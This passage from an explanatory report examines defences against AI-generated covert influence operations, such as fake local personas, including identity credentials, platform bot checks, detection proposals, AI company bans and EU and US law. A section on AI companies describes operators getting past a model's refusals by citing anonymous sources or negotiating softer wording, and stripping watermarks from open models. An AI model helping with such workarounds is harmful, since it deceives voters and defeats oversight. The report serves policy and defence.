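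Idena members could earn only $2 to $14 a round. If accounts on another platform rented for the same amount, thirty false raters would cost $60 to $420 a round, and one pair would cost $4 to $28. These prices may not apply to a discussion group, which doesn't pay its members. Idena paid people for holding accounts, so puppeteers could profit from the accounts themselves. Two of the three researchers own Idena's tokens, although their findings are unfavorable to the network. The case is still good evidence that a few operators can control many accounts even when a test separates humans from bots.

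A strict limit of one identity per person makes renting less attractive because, as Porcelli notes, anyone who rents theirs out gives up their own place on the site. That might deter a resident who enjoys the discussion group, but not someone who never reads it. A rented credential could even help the operator, because Adler and colleagues expect readers to give more credit to statements from verified people. A badge marking Walt as a real person would be accurate if a real person had rented out the account, but his neighbours might take it to mean that his opinions were his own.

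### Who issues the proof, and who goes without

World, a company linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a credential called World ID to people who let it scan their irises, and says it has verified about 18 million people. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) describes plans to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has since added tools for banks and for verifying AI agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could also show when several AI agents act for the same person, without naming that person. This would reveal that Walt and Renee share an operator, but only if the operator registered them. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the guarantee behind World ID holds only if people can't resell or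 share their credentials.

By December 2026, every European Union member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet containing identity data unique to each person in that country. Porcelli proposes using these wallets to hand out anonymous tokens. An issuer would check a person's wallet and sign a batch of tokens without seeing their contents. The person's browser would use one token at each site, to show that a person was vouching for the visit without revealing who. The issuer couldn't help identify the person from the token, because it couldn't recognise the tokens it had signed.

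The wallets can't yet limit each person to one identity. The issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym the wallet creates, but people can delete a pseudonym, create another and ask for more tokens. The European Commission has discussed a stricter kind of pseudonym as a defence against troll farms, but the current technical approach doesn't support it. Porcelli's scheme is a design with no field results, so its effect on fake accounts is unknown.

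A government that issues credentials can withhold them. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer would learn who held tokens and how often they asked for more, though not which sites they visited. It could stop a critic from getting more tokens by revoking the critic's identity data. Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments could suppress dissent in this way, and that people may keep quiet merely because they fear officials can trace them.

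Requiring credentials would exclude other people by accident. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get a credential or keep one. Making credentials optional would let these people keep posting, but readers might then dismiss anyone without one. Schroeder and colleagues raise similar objections and suggest letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically to catch hijacked accounts, and charging small subscription fees. Fees might deter someone with ten thousand accounts, but the bus company could easily pay for two. In a small town, moderators could also accept a new member whom a known resident had met in person, without needing a national database.

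### Human checks, labels and other platform rules

X and Reddit use a lighter check that applies only to suspicious accounts. In October 2026, X began requiring flagged accounts to pass a test meant to prove that a person runs them, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Reddit checks accounts that show signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that users can pass with Face ID or a passkey (a login key stored on a device), and that Reddit is also considering World ID.

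These checks can stop an account that has nobody behind it, but they do much less to stop one operator from running accounts that appear independent. Because Reddit's checks happen on the user's own device, one employee could pass them for both Walt and Renee without giving Reddit a face to compare. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, Reddit also allows people to write posts with AI, though moderators can set stricter rules. The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview might well have passed, since a member of the team checked every comment before it went up.

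Reddit also began showing an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The labels help readers recognise useful bots, but a covert operator has no reason to register for one. If readers come to assume that every account without a label is human, the labels could make Walt more believable. There is little public evidence of how well any of this works. CyberInsider reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, which shows that the problem is large but not how many accounts Reddit misses.

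Platforms can also make new accounts wait before they post or vote. The delay hinders operators in a hurry, such as LKM, the French agency that created most of its network's commenting accounts within two months. But the Malaysian platform was designed to make each account look real for a while before using it, and Walt had been posting since spring.

If a platform displays the country an account posts from, readers may stop believing in a persona whose operator is abroad. Operators can get around this with virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. Anthropic found Iranian operators using VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which it blocks in Iran. Dissidents use the same tools for protection, so a platform that detects and publishes the real location of VPN users could endanger them. A country label also would not expose a local operator such as the bus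 company.

Hiding the number of likes and views would make purchased popularity less useful. The Malaysian platform received a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, an order that would have little point if readers couldn't see the total. But hiding the counts wouldn't weaken the two endorsements from Walt and Renee, who impress their neighbours because of who they seem to be.

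### Continuous detection, shields and commercial penalties

Schroeder and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for dealing with AI swarms. They aim to make operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and don't expect to prevent every one. They didn't test any of the proposals, so the case for each rests on argument.

Their first proposed defence is software that continuously scans live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of how platforms use it. The software would judge accounts by their behaviour rather than the truth of their claims, so no central authority would have to decide what is true. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users can't punish a platform for fakes they don't recognise.

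Governments could therefore require the scans, but they could also use such a law to punish platforms they dislike. Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules through commerce, for instance by having app stores and advertising markets drop platforms that don't comply. This would hurt a platform that tolerates fakes for profit. It would also give app stores and advertising companies great influence over political speech, and honest users would lose access too.

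With the proposed "AI shields", a platform would mark posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let each user hide them or move them down the feed. Shields reduce an operation's reach without banning anyone, so mistakes do less harm, but they would still be common. With the detector that was right about 9 of 209 flagged clusters, a user who hid everything it flagged would hide about 22 genuine groups for every fake one. The paper also proposes pooling users' feedback as an early warning, and acknowledges that a swarm could corrupt it by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents.

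Several of the other proposals are meant to expose the operator:

- Platforms would promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a process for correcting errors.
- Independent researchers would get access to platform data in a form that protects users' privacy.
- An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would collect evidence and publish verified reports that regulators could act on.

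Quick disclosure could warn the town before it votes, though a mistaken warning about the taxpayers' association and the riders' union could ruin a real agreement between them. The observatory would be most useful against an operator who repeats the scheme. Nobody in one town can see that similar conservative and progressive personas have just agreed in forty others, but researchers who compare towns might.

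The paper also proposes shrinking the market for manipulation. Platforms would stop paying for content that swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The rules would cover political parties and officeholders as well as foreign operators. The bus company earns nothing from Walt's posts and can write them itself, so these measures would affect it only if it bought the accounts from a commercial seller.

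Clearly labelled AI agents could answer manipulation with accurate information, but the paper describes this as perhaps the most dangerous idea of all, because a government could use them to suppress dissent or promote itself. It recommends allowing them only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. It also recommends teaching people in advance to recognise manipulation, and that AI companies submit their most advanced models to standard tests of persuasive power.

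These measures need support from people who may benefit from the problem. Schroeder and colleagues note that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and that technology companies may fear a backlash from whichever party their rules affect.

### What AI companies can refuse or ban

AI companies can act before an operation has an audience. When Anthropic finds one, it bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve detection, and often shares identifying details with other companies and researchers. Outsiders also help find operations. For example, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, led Anthropic to the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic.

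Models can also refuse requests, but operators often find a way around the refusal. In the radio case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a false dossier as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. The content gave the model a reason to object in both cases, but Walt's post about the cost of widening a road does not, because the deception is in who appears to be speaking.

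It is hard to know how much bans achieve. Anthropic stopped LKM's network before it had built a real audience, but most such networks never find one. Banned operators also come back. The tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation was about someone who had returned to OpenAI's services after earlier misuse. Still, bans slow operators down, and the evidence that companies share can help a platform link accounts that appear unrelated.

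An operator who runs an open model privately has no account for an AI company to ban. This gap matters more for opposed personas than for mass campaigns, because two personas need so little text that even a small model can write it. Bans will mostly affect operators who want a commercial model's quality or convenience, or who don't expect anyone to investigate.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most directly relevant rules. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The law firm Cobalt says that anyone who uses AI to create deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever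 is higher, according to the compliance site ComplianceHub.

If the town were in the EU, the AI Act would probably require the bus company to label Walt's endorsement as AI-generated, and few neighbours would then believe Walt was a real person. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The bus company could easily have someone review the posts, but it would hardly want to publicly take responsibility for them. The labelling requirement also wouldn't apply if an employee wrote the posts without AI.

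A separate rule requires AI providers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), it applies from 2 August to systems launched on or after that day, and from 2 December to those already on the market. Marks could help a platform notice that Walt's posts came from an AI, but Adler and colleagues point out that people can alter text to avoid detection and, with some open models, delete the marking code. The marks also wouldn't show who was using the AI.

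The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended to influence how people vote, were also due in August. But the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them until 2 December 2027.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to give approved researchers access to data. A platform can remove a covert account under these duties without knowing who runs it.

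In the United States, a 2018 California law bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to influence their votes. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automated, so the bus company might avoid the ban by having an employee write some of Walt's posts. State laws on AI in political campaigns mostly concern deepfakes of candidates, which the company doesn't need to run Walt and Renee. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that bot-disclosure rules required people to reveal that an account was a bot but not who was behind it. Under such rules, the company could disclose that Walt and Renee are bots without disclosing that it runs both.

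These laws differ most in how well they would work against an operator hiding in another country:

| Rule | Who must comply | Effect on a covert foreign operator |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, disclosure of AI text | Whoever uses the AI | Applies if people in the EU see the text, but authorities must identify the operator before they can fine it |
| AI Act, machine-readable marks | AI providers | Can mark text from commercial models, but not from an open model with the marking removed |
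| Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Can lead a platform to remove the accounts wherever the operator is |
| California's bot law | Whoever runs the bot | Hard to enforce against someone unidentified or abroad |

A local company is easier to regulate because it wants the town's business. The council could require every bidder for the bus contract to declare any advocacy it has paid for, including accounts it runs under other names, and reserve the right to cancel the contract if the declaration is false. The company would then have to keep any undeclared advocacy secret for as long as the buses ran, not just until the town ordered them.
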